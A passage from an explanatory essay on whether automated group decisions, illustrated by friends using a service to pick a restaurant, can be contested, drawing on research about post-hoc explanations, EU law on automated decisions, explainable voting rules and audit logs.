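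### When the explainer has something to gain

The case for after-the-fact reasons is weakest when whoever provides the reason benefits from the choice. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers looking for a bug, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a bank's refusal of a loan. The bank knows the customer may use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest.

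Whoever explains a decision may have many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues studied methods that explain a single decision by a complicated model, for instance by finding a change that would have reversed it. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 such explanations for each person. On a breast cancer dataset, they compared explanations for a classifier that was 96% accurate with explanations for one trained on random labels. The two sets were hard to tell apart, so a reasonable-looking explanation was little evidence that the classifier had learned anything.

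Friends choosing dinner mostly want the same thing, but the service they use may have a different interest. If it earned a commission from W, it would have a reason to recommend W and call it the fairest choice. Bordt and colleagues also point out that a provider has more incentive to be truthful in a long relationship, where a false explanation can damage trust. A tourist who uses a service once doesn't give it that incentive.

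They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. This applies less strongly to exact aggregation rules, because a program that adds three ratings does have a single true reason for its choice. Anyone with the table of ratings can also check whether X has the highest total, regardless of the motives behind the claim.

Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore a system's explanations and test its decisions directly if they can query it. Chloe could do this by changing ratings in new conversations and repeating each request. But she would need everyone's ratings and would have to run dozens of tests before dinner, which few people would do.

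### Legal rights to contest

The law offers little help with everyday group choices. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Bordt and colleagues summarise it, lets people ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest a decision. These rights apply only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. A restaurant recommendation would almost certainly not qualify, since it has no such effect and the friends can ignore it.

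Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is no more useful here. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, but again only if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Choosing a restaurant isn't one of the high-risk uses the Act lists. A system that automatically assigned hospital shifts based on nurses' preferences might come closer to meeting the thresholds in these laws.

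Even where a right to an explanation applies, it may not solve the problem of false reasons. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that policy texts on explainability leave open whether people should get an explanation before or after a decision. The timing matters for Chloe because an aggregator can't tailor a reason to a choice it hasn't made yet.

### What would make the choice contestable

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) lists explanations as only one feature of a contestable system, alongside ways to request intervention and tools for scrutiny. A few fairly simple measures would help people contest a group choice, though each has a drawback.

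The friends could name the rule before the aggregator sees the ratings. In *Explainable Voting*, Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) propose something similar for Borda's method. They suggest promising voters in advance that the result will satisfy certain principles, then showing that it does. They prove that the number of steps needed to show this grows at most with the square of the number of options. The number of voters matters much less, and their explanation for an election with more than 3,000 voters was barely longer than for one with eight.

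Naming the rule early makes the result easier to manipulate. If Chloe knows the rule is least misery, she can lower her ratings of W, X and Y to 0. Z then wins with a lowest rating of 1, although Ana and Ben both hate it. The friends could reduce this risk by submitting their ratings before anyone announces the rule, provided whoever picks the rule hasn't seen the ratings. They would also have to accept the result, even if some of them might have avoided it by choosing the rule after seeing the ratings.

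Ordinary code could then calculate the winner. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work this way. A language model drafts statements that a group might agree on, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. Tessler and colleagues call the rule "a transparent lever" because people can see how it weighs different views and can change it.

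A calculation can still give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong. In the system that Tessler and colleagues describe, a member might accept the voting rule but reject the ranking that the model predicted for them. If a chatbot estimated the ratings from the friends' remarks, each friend would have to confirm their ratings before the program ran, which would make using a chatbot less convenient.

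Publishing the ratings would let everyone check the result, but Ana would learn that Chloe gave her favourite restaurant a 1. People who expect their ratings to be published may rate less honestly. *An Argumentative Framework for Generating Explainable Group Recommendations* (van Kuijk, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2023) proposes privacy-preserving explanations for groups, but members can't check an explanation that hides the ratings.

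A narrower check could reveal much less. To test the claim that W won under least misery, the friends could hold an anonymous poll asking whether anyone rated W 1 or lower and whether anyone rated Y 1 or lower. If the answers are yes for W and no for Y, the claim is false. Checking a claim about totals reveals more. If Chloe learns that W's total is 17, she can subtract her own 1 to find that Ana and Ben gave it 16 between them, so each must have rated it at least 6. In a group of two, the total would reveal the other person's exact rating.

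The friends would need a log of the rule, the ratings and the winner for each dinner to catch an aggregator that changes its rule to suit one member. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, so the log shouldn't exist only on a provider's servers. If each friend's favourite were equally likely to win, five dinners in a row at Ana's favourite would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. But if Ana and Ben usually agree, majority rule could easily produce the same run. The friends could tell these cases apart only if the log kept everyone's ratings, which would create a lasting record of who disliked whose favourite restaurants.
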